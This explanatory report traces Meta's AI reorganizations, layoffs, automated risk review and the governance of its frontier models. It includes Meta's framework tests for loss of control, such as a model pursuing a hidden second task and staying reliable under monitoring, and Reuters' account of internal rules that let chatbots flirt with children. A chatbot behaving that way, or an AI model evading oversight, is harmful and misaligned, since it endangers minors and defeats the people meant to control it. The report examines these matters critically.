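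The rest of AGI Foundations went to the product unit, the infrastructure unit and FAIR. Glover points out that Wang did not list TBD Lab as a destination. Wang may have taken some of the group into the lab anyway, since Zuckerberg had written in June that Meta would ask several people from across its AI organization to join. But most of the people who had trained Llama, including its safety tuning, would not work on its successor. They had learned from several generations of models which attacks worked and which kinds of training made a model refuse too much. Little of that knowledge is in the published papers, especially for Llama 4.

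Wang's team also abandoned Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model of the old line, and started again. Glover, Chang and Wang all cite a New York Times report that the team was considering a closed model. Zuckerberg's plan in June had included Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but Meta's next major model was Muse Spark.

### A new job for FAIR

Wang wrote that FAIR would be an "innovation engine" for MSL and feed its research directly into TBD Lab's training runs. Glover calls this a major shift for the lab.

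It was also nearly the opposite of the return to long-term research that LeCun had expected in April. Four months later, Wang was asking FAIR to supply ideas for the language models that LeCun doubted.

The change could have helped safety work. Since 2023, a FAIR researcher who discovered, for example, why models lie could publish the finding and hope that someone in GenAI read it. Wang's plan was supposed to bring such findings into the next training run, but FAIR would only offer them, and TBD Lab would decide what to do with them.

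Meta froze hiring at MSL at about the same time, and new hires and moves between teams required Alexandr Wang's personal approval, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Glover relays. By then Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers from its competitors, some on nine-figure pay packages. Chang and Wang write that longtime employees resented the difference in pay, and Glover reports that some of Meta's veteran researchers threatened to quit.

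Glover counted this reorganization as the fourth in less than six months, while ETCentric counted it as the third in three months. Outside observers disagreed about how worrying the repeated changes were. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Goldman that "a lot of pivoting" was inevitable in such a fast-moving field. Cat Valverde, who runs a consultancy, told Glover that adding new hires to that much upheaval "just compounds the mess", and took the hiring freeze as a sign that Meta wanted to settle its reporting lines before adding more people.

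Proulx is probably right about the technology, but changes to reporting lines matter, particularly to people whose work depends on knowing whom to warn. An engineer who raised a concern about Llama with Al-Dahle in July would have had to raise it again with someone else in September.

### October 2025: about 600 jobs

Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL on October 22, 2025. It confirmed the number that day, according to the Associated Press's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and the infrastructure teams. TBD Lab had no layoffs and kept recruiting.

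Wang explained the cuts in a memo quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). He wrote that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be "more load-bearing".

This is sensible advice for running an engineering group, and it follows from the principle of talent density that Wang had recommended to Zuckerberg in April. Meta's AI units had a coordination problem. TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division* (2025), drawing on CNBC, describes FAIR and the product teams as often competing for computing resources. Wang also did not write that he wanted fewer objections. But a safety check is one of the conversations a team has before it makes a decision. If a manager tries to reduce the number of those conversations, somebody has to make sure that the useful ones are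 kept, and the sentences that reached the press give no sign that Wang had worked out which ones those were.

It is hard to tell what share of the division Meta cut, because Chang and Wang give its size that August only as "several thousand". The 600 jobs would be a fifth of a division of 3,000 people, or a tenth of one of 6,000. The reports don't break down the 600 by unit, so outsiders can't tell whether FAIR lost a few dozen researchers or half its staff. If Wang was right to expect most of those affected to find other jobs at Meta, the cuts reduced the company's headcount by fewer than 600.

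In October Meta cut jobs in the product unit, the infrastructure unit and FAIR, the same three units to which it had sent the staff of AGI Foundations in August. This doesn't prove that the people who built Llama suffered more than others. A company that wants to protect its newest hires will cut jobs in other units, and everyone who had worked on Llama was in those units. But within two months Meta had moved these employees away from the frontier models and then put their jobs at risk.

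Meta told at least some of the affected workers that they would lose access to its internal systems immediately and need not do any more work, though they stayed on the payroll until November 21. Severance was a decent 16 weeks' pay plus two more for each year of service, minus the notice period. Cutting off access immediately protects a company's secrets, but it leaves departing workers little opportunity to hand over a half-finished test or explain to a successor why a dataset has gaps.

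### LeCun leaves

Yann LeCun left Meta on November 20, 2025, to start a new company. The date comes from a copy of Wikipedia's article *Meta Superintelligence Labs*.

NDTV gives a blunter reason, that LeCun quit instead of reporting to Wang. This can't be quite right, because Wang's August memo had already made LeCun report to him, and LeCun stayed for another three months. He may well have disliked the arrangement, since he was a celebrated, long-established scientist and Wang was a businessman in his twenties. But there was also a disagreement about science, which would have been reason enough to leave, since Meta had just reassigned LeCun's laboratory to help with language models.

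When LeCun left, Meta lost the person who could most easily have contradicted Wang in public. His reputation did not depend on Meta, and he habitually said what he thought of language models, whether or not it suited the company. He had no authority over Llama's release dates, however, and was not a safety advocate in the usual sense.

Fergus had been running FAIR day to day since May and is the last head of the lab named in these accounts. No reliable public figure exists for its size after the cuts. FAIR survived as a unit. According to SuanNi's summary in *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, Wang still described MSL as made up of TBD Lab, Friedman's product group and FAIR on a podcast after the release of Muse Spark.

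### TBD Lab, and the people who left it

Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* describes the lab as it was in mid-2026. It had about 100 researchers, who worked in a secure part of Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Visitors needed a special badge, and employees from other teams had occasionally tried to sneak in. Wang and Zuckerberg had offices inside.

A few per cent of the people in a division of thousands thus built Meta's frontier models. Keeping such a group small and private makes sense because its methods are valuable to competitors, but it also makes it harder for colleagues in other units to notice when something is going wrong. TBD Lab required a badge, whereas a sceptic at FAIR in 2022 could follow a model's progress by having lunch with the right people.

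Meta said it had rebuilt its methods "from the ground up" for Muse Spark, but people familiar with the project told the reporters that the model used some code and datasets associated with Llama 4. Both statements could be true, because engineers can rebuild a training system and still use old data in it. If the datasets included Llama's safety examples, Muse Spark reused part of the earlier tuning work after the unit that did it no longer existed.

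Some people left despite high pay. Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive, left for OpenAI after seven months. Andrew Tulloch's departure attracted more attention because of Meta's efforts to recruit him. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, recounts those efforts, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before he left for OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab. In 2025 he turned down an offer from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion with strong bonuses and stock performance. He rejoined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum.

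Tulloch told colleagues on September 9, 2026, the day after Meta launched the Muse agent, that he was leaving. He did not say where he was going, and Meta declined to comment. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, adds that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta had successfully launched the agent and a new family of open models. The delay suggests an orderly exit rather than a resignation in protest.

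MSL was also hiring. Two weeks earlier, Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had joined it from OpenAI, as a source confirmed to Fried (2026) for *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Leading researchers were moving between all the large AI companies that summer, so the departures from Meta don't show that its researchers were unusually unhappy. LeCun left to start a company and Pang joined a competitor, while the reports on Tulloch give no reason for his exit. The day before Tulloch announced he was leaving, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI companies were racing to build something uncontrollable, as 杨 notes, but none of these accounts attributes a departure from Meta to such worries. The turnover still made promises about how a model would be tested less reliable, because the person who made them might be working for a competitor by the time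 of the test.

### 2026: AI work outside the division

During 2026 Meta gave some important AI work to executives other than Wang. In January it set up Meta Compute, which Wang depended on for chips, to plan how the company would obtain and allocate computing capacity. Its leaders were Santosh Janardhan, the longtime head of infrastructure, Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, and Daniel Gross, a vice president of product who had been Friedman's partner in his investment firm. Janardhan announced in November that he would step down early in 2027, according to News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026). Dave Brown, who had come from Amazon earlier in the year, was to succeed him.

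In March, Meta created the applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, who reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Bosworth had overseen FAIR until it moved to Cox in January 2024, and the new organization again gave him a role in Meta's language models. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Saba planned two teams: one to build interfaces and tools, and one to handle tasks, data collection and evaluations. Together they would form a "data engine" to improve the models that Wang's division trained. Up to 50 people could report to one manager.

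Journalists soon disagreed about whether this reduced Wang's authority. The argument that it did rests largely on a New York Times report that NDTV repeats. Wang wanted to focus on catching up with Google and OpenAI, while Bosworth and Cox wanted to draw on Facebook and Instagram data to build products people would use. Wang had also complained to colleagues about Zuckerberg's "tight grip", and some of his researchers now reported to other executives. Kahn describes a milder and widespread interpretation, that Zuckerberg was hedging by keeping product-focused work going alongside Wang's.

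Anonymous sources at Meta denied that the new organization reduced Wang's role, telling NDTV that it was meant to strengthen the work on superintelligence. NDTV put the denial in the headline of a new version, *New AI Venture Doesn't Scale Back Alexandr Wang's Role*, but kept the opening sentence, which reports that Zuckerberg appears to be reducing Wang's influence. That claim also came from anonymous sources.

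The Ars Technica article is more useful because it draws on interviews with current and former employees and with associates of Wang. It describes him as one of Meta's most influential executives in June 2026. It also reports that critics inside the company found his leadership frenetic and thought he had oversold modest progress. Russ Salakhutdinov, a former Meta vice president of AI research, was more generous: "Alex knows what he doesn't know and he's willing to listen." These accounts don't suggest that Wang was about to leave. Most likely, the March changes ended his exclusive control over some of the work that improves the models but left him in control of training them.

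The loss might even be good for safety. An evaluator in Saba's organization who finds a fault in a model can report it to Bosworth, who has no need to defend TBD Lab's work. Nobody inside MSL has that much independence. But Saba said his organization's purpose was to make the models better faster, and evaluations for that purpose mostly test for things a model can't yet do. With 50 people to a manager, an evaluator might also wait some time to discuss any other kind of problem.

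Meta then reorganized far beyond its AI units. *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (Chandler, 2026) reported in June that the company had laid off 8,000 employees and moved another 7,000 to new AI teams. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are round and the article appeared in a minor outlet. If they are roughly right, Meta transferred more people than MSL may have employed when Wang reorganized it. The transfers would change the balance between Wang and Bosworth more than any memo if several thousand of those employees went to Bosworth.

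Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, wrote in August that Meta had planned to eliminate thousands more jobs but dropped the plan because its AI was not good enough for it.

### One executive, and who can overrule him

These changes mainly put model building, research and most AI product work under Wang. Cox had held a similar position from January 2024, so concentrating this work under one person was not new. But Al-Dahle, not Cox, ran the team that built Llama, so when someone at FAIR thought a model was not ready, Cox could at least hear both sides before deciding, even though he wanted the model for his products.

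Wang runs TBD Lab himself. If a researcher at FAIR thinks the lab's next model needs more work, the complaint goes to Fergus and then to Wang. A product manager's complaint goes through Friedman to Wang in the same way. The August memo removed a step that had existed under Cox, and none of the 2026 changes restored it. Saba's staff and the leaders of Meta Compute do not report to Wang and could slow him down by withholding data or chips, but neither group is responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

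Wang's only superior is Zuckerberg, who has an office in the same secure area. Wang has reportedly complained that Zuckerberg already involves himself closely. Zuckerberg is not a neutral judge either, since Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. At a gathering of executives in Hawaii at the end of 2025, the chief financial officer, Susan Li, took Wang aside several times to stress, as he remembers it, "that this model has to work".

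## Meta's company-wide risk review and its automation

Michel Protti runs the review that Meta's new products go through before launch. He works outside Wang's division, and Zuckerberg cannot remove him without a board committee's consent. That protection comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC was concerned with personal data, but Meta has since extended the review to other risks, including harm to minors and dangerous content.

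### What the FTC required

In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. The FTC (2019) announced the settlement on July 24, after its commissioners approved it by three votes to two. A federal judge approved it on April 23, 2020. Four days later, the FTC issued its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which contains the detailed terms and lasts 20 years.

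Before Meta introduces or changes any product, service or practice that uses personal information, it must assess the risks to that information, the safeguards, and whether users get enough notice. It must then record whether it approved the project, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If a project poses a material risk, as with a completely new product, one aimed at minors or one that uses health data, Meta must also write a longer statement. The statement must list any other known safeguards that Meta decided against and explain why. This may be the most useful requirement, because it leaves a record of the arguments made by cautious reviewers who were overruled.

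Zuckerberg and an outside assessor receive a quarterly report on these reviews, and the FTC can ask for a copy. The assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years and may not rely mainly on what Meta's managers say. It also meets a committee of independent directors every quarter, partly without management present. A majority of that committee must agree before Meta can remove the assessor or the chief privacy officer for product, the post Protti took up as part of the settlement. Zuckerberg must personally certify each quarter that Meta is complying, and a false certification could expose him to criminal penalties.

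The FTC later tried to tighten the order. In an April filing, Meta (2024) argued that the FTC could not change the terms without Meta's consent, and objected that the FTC was treating gaps in the privacy programme as proof that it didn't work.

The order protects the privacy, confidentiality and "integrity" of user information. Integrity here means protection from unauthorized destruction, corruption or falsification, whereas Meta usually uses the word for its work against abuse. The order therefore doesn't require Meta to check whether a chatbot's output is false or encourages violence. Meta added reviews of that kind itself, although other laws, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, require it to protect users from harmful content. In June 2025 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) interviewed Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, for *Meta's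 risk evolution* (2025), which describes how Meta recently expanded the review to cover more kinds of risk.

### One feature on its way to launch

Suppose a team wants the Meta AI assistant to remember what people tell it about their health, so that a user who mentions a nut allergy in March gets nut-free recipes in June. The feature uses personal information in a new way, and health information is sensitive, so the order would require a written statement.

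Until 2025, teams started a risk review with standardized forms about what a feature collects and why. Experts often spent hours gathering the information for these forms, writes Protti (2026) in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*.

A group of privacy experts assessed the project next, according to an older version of Meta's privacy page. They had backgrounds in law, policy, product, engineering and security, and could require changes before launch. A lawyer might have asked for clearer consent, and a security specialist might have asked which employees could read the notes. Because Meta's principles include collecting as little data as possible, someone should also have asked why the assistant needed to keep a whole conversation instead of just the word "nuts". A programme manager ran the discussion and looked for what Meta's job advertisement *Privacy Program Manager, AI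 Product* calls "consensus-based" solutions.

If the group could not agree, the dispute went to a central leadership review and then, if necessary, to Zuckerberg. Once it was settled, engineers checked whether the team had built what it had promised. If the team had promised to let users delete the allergy from the assistant's memory, for example, the engineers would look for the code that deleted it.

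This process is better suited to questions about data than to finding out whether the assistant will recommend satay despite remembering the allergy. Reviewers could ask for test results, but they would presumably depend on the people who built the assistant to supply them.

In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company describes risk review as mandatory for new launches and reserves catastrophic risk for a separate decision about the model, made inside MSL. For a new assistant, the division looks roughly like this:

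| Question | Process | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use personal data in ways people wouldn't expect? | Risk review | The FTC order |
| Could its answers harm a teenager or spread falsehoods? | Risk review | Meta's own policy and, in some places, the law |
| Does it comply with the law where it launches? | Risk review | National and regional laws |
| Could its model help someone make a biological weapon? | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Meta's own rules |

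Reviewers can insist on an age limit in the Meta AI app, but not in one that a stranger builds on Llama.

### Instant decisions

On May 31, 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported, citing internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the areas of risk and the requirements for addressing them. The team would confirm that it had met those requirements before launching the feature.

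People would still review some projects, for example if the risks were new or the team wanted more advice. But human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it. That discretion matters more than the 90% figure, since a team that considers its feature ordinary has no reason to request a reviewer. It may consider the feature ordinary because nobody outside the team has looked at it.

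Protti had announced the change internally that March as a way of "empowering product teams" and simplifying decisions. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and integrity.

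These statements can be partly reconciled. Changing the colour of a button in the parental controls counts as a change to a youth product, but it doesn't require discussion with a lawyer. But NPR lists critical updates to Meta's algorithms and new safety features among the changes that the system would mostly approve, and those don't sound low-risk.

A former executive said that launching more things with less scrutiny meant higher risks. Zvika Krieger, who directed Meta's Responsible Innovation work until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not primarily judge them on privacy. He had seen some earlier self-assessments become "box-checking exercises". Meta's *Privacy progress update* now describes privacy as a core part of engineers' performance evaluations. Krieger's knowledge of the incentives may be out of date, though an engineer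 can still gain more from launching early than from completing a questionnaire carefully.

An employee close to the review called the change "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers were there to provide a human view of what could go wrong. This person's job may have been at risk, but the objection is still valid. Another former employee thought the plan was self-defeating, since outsiders regularly find problems in Meta's launches that the company should have taken more seriously. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She said a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI, with people checking it.

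European users may notice less of a difference because, under the plan, decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland. The documents don't commit Meta to having a person make each of those decisions, but the exception is somewhat at odds with the company's presentation of automation as an improvement.

The FTC order probably permits this automation. It requires a review before each launch but doesn't require a person to carry it out, and it directs Meta to adjust its programme when more efficient methods appear. Meta must still identify the risks properly and write the longer statements for sensitive projects. The assessor has to judge whether an automated review meets those requirements.

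### The October 2025 layoffs

On October 23, 2025, the day after the job cuts at MSL, Protti told Meta's risk organization that it would lose staff too. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports on his memo, citing Business Insider. Protti wrote that moving away from "bespoke, manual reviews" had produced more accurate and reliable results, so Meta needed fewer people in some areas. The remaining staff would focus on complex and high-impact work. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the cuts and attributed them partly to the "maturity" of the programme.

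Protti did not say how many risk team employees were let go. The New York Times put the number at more than 100, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025).

Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the affected teams seem to be responsible for complying with the FTC settlement. Drawing on press reports, it adds that Meta was merging three privacy and regulatory groups into one office, managed from London. Its best case for Meta is that Protti wrote about automation in general, not AI, and that a company that had hired heavily and worked chaotically in the early 2020s could well have replaced some manual work with better processes. For example, a simple program can check whether a database deletes old records on time.

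The claim about accuracy is harder to accept without evidence, and the published parts of the memo contain none. Meta reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If it automates 90% of these reviews, people would still have to do about 180. It's unclear whether enough staff remain to handle these difficult cases, because the size of the remaining staff isn't public.

### AI at the centre, 2026

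In March 2026 Protti announced that Meta was turning its Privacy Review into a broader Risk Review "with AI at its core". The AI fills in much of the paperwork, points out the relevant requirements, and looks for problems in product proposals and in code as engineers write it. In most cases it also makes the first assessment. Experts check its accuracy and oversee the system, and manual work is meant to be the fallback.

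Finding a problem while the code is half written is an advantage. Under the old process, the team might have spent three months building the allergy feature before reviewers discovered that it kept too much data. Protti also describes a larger role for people than the 2025 documents did, although he doesn't say whether an expert checks every decision or only a sample.

Automating the paperwork creates a new risk, however. If the AI drafts a feature's description and leaves out that teenagers will have access to the feature, the AI that assesses the description may not flag a problem. The product team should notice the omission, but people read a form less carefully when somebody else has filled it in.

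Meta says that senior experts make the critical decisions about AI products that existing requirements don't cover, and that the company then turns those decisions into reusable requirements. For example, experts would review the first assistant that remembers allergies, and later ones would have to meet the requirements that came out of that review. Meta has hundreds of such requirements. Its newer description of risk review doesn't mention the escalation to Zuckerberg, so it is unclear who now settles disputes among the experts.

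Cohn-Gordon (2026), a Meta engineer, argues for automation in a conference talk, *Privacy Review for Non-Maniacs*. He compares manual privacy review to making programmers fill in a questionnaire and send screenshots to prove that their software passes its tests, which he says only a maniac would do when a computer can run the tests automatically. He is right about requirements that a computer can test, such as whether a product uses the company's deletion tools, but it is much harder to write a test for whether a chatbot has become too intimate with a 13-year-old.

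The industry's advice is more cautious than Meta's announcements. In November 2026 the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at the law firm Hunton, published a report that drew on two workshops it held with Meta. According to Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* (2026), the report recommends that companies automate low-risk, high-volume tasks first and expand only as their oversight improves. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The experts at Meta who double-check the AI's first assessment would be prone to this bias.

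### The Content Risk Standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Global News published the Reuters text under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

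The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a chatbot to write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false statements about real people if it labelled them as untrue. Among other restrictions, a chatbot could not give definitive medical advice or encourage users to break the law.

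According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had not enforced those policies consistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the new version.

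Calling a rule an error is odd when three departments have approved it. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages, or each department assumed another had checked the part about children, in which case the approvals were a weak safeguard. If the approvers did read those passages, they misjudged them badly.

Reuters doesn't say that the company-wide review examined this document, so the case isn't direct evidence that the review failed. But Meta drew its reviewers from some of the same professions, and content rules like these determine what a reviewer looks for. A reviewer who checked a flirtatious chatbot against the Standards would have passed it, and an automated system would have reached the same result faster.

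The case also complicates the argument against automation, because people approved these rules. Human review does not guarantee good judgement, but it gives someone the chance to read a rule, find it appalling and object. Meta loses some of those chances when it turns past decisions into automatic requirements. In this case the objection came from journalists, much as the former employee had predicted to NPR in May.

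Meta's experience with social media may have made the mistake easier to make. Its integrity staff had spent years deciding which user posts to leave up, and a platform may have reasons to tolerate a post it would never write itself. Evelyn Douek, who studies content rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a company producing such material is clearly in a different moral position from one that lets users post it.

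The reaction in Congress included a letter from Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. The letter, published by his office, urged Meta to keep minors away from its AI chatbots altogether, as he had in 2023, and criticized both the rules and the staff approvals. It could not compel Meta to act. The FTC order offered no obvious remedy either, because the worst passages concerned what chatbots said to children, not what Meta did with their data.

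### Delay, changes and independence

Reviewers have much more influence over Meta's products than over the underlying models. They can make approval depend on clearer consent, a shorter storage period or an age limit, and the technical check before launch makes it harder for a team to ignore these conditions. The Content Risk Standards did affect model training, but in that case the involvement of lawyers and policy staff made the chatbots more permissive than they should have been.

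Reviewers' power to delay a launch has weakened. The order still allows for rejection, and until 2025 a product team had to wait for the reviewers' approval. A team that gets an instant decision no longer has to wait for anyone else. Neither Meta nor its critics name an AI feature that the reviewers stopped, although the quarterly reports to Zuckerberg and the assessor should list any rejected on privacy grounds.

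Protti's position is unusually independent, since he doesn't work for the people who build the models and the board committee can protect him from dismissal. But under the older process, Zuckerberg made the final decision in disputes, and he also wants Wang's models to succeed. The order doesn't protect the reviewers' jobs, and Protti himself announced that Meta needed fewer reviewers.

The outside assessor's job is limited to the privacy programme, so if a reviewer had objected to chatbots flirting with children and been overruled, the assessor would have had no duty to look into it.

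## Safety teams and sign-off inside Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds the model behind Meta's chatbot, also decides whether that model could help someone make a weapon. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, shares the decision with a director of alignment and risk who works for him. Meta named these posts in a set of rules dated April 7, 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark. Michel Protti's reviewers can put conditions on a chatbot feature, but they have no part in the decision about weapons.

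### The people who test the models

Meta's "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and "AI Security Team" wrote the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. In the AI industry, preparedness means testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. The title page doesn't list GenAI Trust, a team that had helped with LlamaFirewall a year earlier.

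The title page lists Summer Yue as the only contact. Like Wang, she came from Scale AI. TBPN Digest's *Meta's Super Intelligence Lab talent surge* reported in July 2025 that she was joining him to work on alignment and safety, after six years at Google DeepMind and a period as Scale's vice president of research. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue* adds that she had been Scale's director of safety and standards. Both sources are weak, and the first misspells her name, but they agree with each other and with the email address in Meta's report.

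Yue was very probably the director of alignment and risk when Meta released Muse Spark. The rules make that director responsible for safety reports, and IQ.wiki describes her as a director at MSL. But Meta's documents don't give her that title. Nathaniel Li was the contact for the next report, in July 2026, which could mean that Meta had a new director or only that someone else was answering the email.

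A director who worked with Wang at Scale may get his attention more easily, but she may also find it harder to oppose him because her career at two companies has been tied to his.

The first team's name puts alignment and testing together. If the alignment staff also train the model to refuse requests, the same team trains the model and tests it. According to its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta partly addresses this by withholding certain tests from the people who do the training, so that they can't tune the model to pass them.

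Meta trained its earlier models to refuse requests scenario by scenario, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). For Muse Spark, staff turned the company's guidelines into testable principles and trained the model on the reasons behind them. This method is promising, since training on reasons had worked well in the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Meta doesn't say which team wrote the principles.

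### Fourteen weeks with Virtue AI

On June 25, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that MSL was hiring Virtue AI's founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of their team. The startup made tools that automatically attacked companies' AI systems to find weaknesses, and others that restrained the systems while they were running. Meta hired the people without buying the company, as it had done in March with Dreamer, a startup that helped people build AI agents.

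In the internal post that Axios saw, Meta called keeping increasingly capable agents safe "foundational". Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, who ran AI products, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. None would report to the director of alignment and risk. The arrangement made some sense, because Virtue's tools protect a product in use and Meta was about to launch a personal agent. But safety specialists now worked under three managers, and Wang was the lowest-ranking executive with authority over all of them.

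On October 2, Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Gold that the company was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026). He blamed clashing work styles and said that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". He added that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* lists all three founders among those leaving. Gold counts four months between hiring and departure, but it was a little over 14 weeks.

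Stone's explanation may be accurate. Startup founders often dislike large companies, and Song had another career to return to. She is a professor at Berkeley and co-directs a research centre there (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). But "work styles" could refer to a disagreement about meetings or about whether a product was ready. None of this coverage reports that the founders objected to a release.

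What Meta lost is easier to assess than why the Virtue staff left. Virtue had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, so its staff had some basis for comparing Meta's precautions with those of its competitors. Meta had hired them to secure its agents, and it announced their departure 24 days after launching its most ambitious agent.

### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

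Meta published its first rules for catastrophic risk, the Frontier AI Framework, on February 3, 2025, while GenAI still ran Llama. It replaced them 14 months later with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and attached a list of the changes.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main standard for a "high" or "critical" rating | The model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe | The model could "substantially contribute" to one |
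| Response to "critical" | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| Response to "high" | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Response to "moderate" | Release | Deploy |
| Deciders | No particular post | Chief AI officer; director of alignment and risk |

The new standard for rating a model is stricter. Suppose a model can talk a chemistry graduate through a difficult step in making a nerve agent, and two competing models can do the same. An attacker could use one of the others, so the model doesn't "uniquely enable" the attack. But it is still a material factor, which is how Meta defines a substantial contribution, so it should now get a high rating.

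Meta also compares a model's danger with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so it can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. Its security engineers had come close to doing that with Llama 3.

The consequences of a bad rating are less strict than before. In version 1.1 of the old framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and the risk could not be mitigated, "we will stop development". The corresponding sentence from 2026 is almost identical but omits those words. Meta may now continue development "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". Although a critical model might contribute to mass deaths, Meta also promises to guard its weights against theft only as far as is "commercially practicable".

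The old rule also required judgment, since somebody had to decide whether the risk could be mitigated. The new rule would still lead to a stop if Wang and the director found a risk unacceptable. But under the old rule, an engineer who wanted a halt could have quoted the word "stop" to a manager, and would now have to argue that the risk is unacceptable.

Meta had a reasonable case for the change. More models will get a high rating under the stricter standard, and a flat ban on releasing them would cover even a model that runs on Meta's own servers behind good filters. But the timing was awkward, because Muse Spark, released the next day, had a high rating before safeguards, and Meta must have known when it finished the rules that they would apply to that model first. In its launch-day post, Meta called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is true of the ratings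 but hard to defend for the consequences of a high rating.

The framework also contains some usable detail about how a model gets its rating. In cybersecurity, testers start with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. It gets ten attempts at each. If it succeeds at least once in 75% or more of the exercises in any category, it moves on to harder tests, and Meta can't deploy it until they are complete. This first test is sensitive. A model with only a 13% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten:

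1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

In the harder tests, a model could earn a high rating by getting through a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm.

The new category, loss of control, means that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. This could begin if Meta's pre-release tests or its post-release monitoring stopped being reliable, and Meta tests for both. Early checks include whether a model can pursue a second, hidden task while performing the one it was given, and whether it can do programming work that would take a professional two hours or more.

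Meta also promises to publish a report on each frontier model it releases, with test results and the reasons for its decision to release the model. It made no such promise for Llama 4.

### Who can approve a model

The framework describes the decision in three passages that are not quite consistent. In the first, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the model's risk level. In the second, the chief AI officer *or* the director decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve deployment. In the third, on accountability, deployment takes place "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer".

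If the director wants two more weeks of testing and Wang does not, under the second passage the director can ask for the tests, but Wang can approve the model. Meta provides no rule for resolving this disagreement, but Wang would presumably prevail because he supervises the director. If the director wants to release the model and Wang wants to wait, Wang can delay the release under the third passage. Wang can therefore block a release alone and probably approve one alone, while the director probably cannot do either for long.

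The rating gives the director more influence than the approval does. The "and" in the first passage suggests that the director and Wang must agree on the rating. A director who refused to accept "moderate" for an unprotected model could force Wang either to add safeguards or to overrule a subordinate on a point that Meta has promised to explain in public.

Wang's position is unusual because he also runs TBD Lab, which trains the model, and oversees the entire testing and mitigation process. He must make sure the director has enough people, money and computing power, which his own researchers also want. When Meta revises the framework, he and the director confirm the new version.

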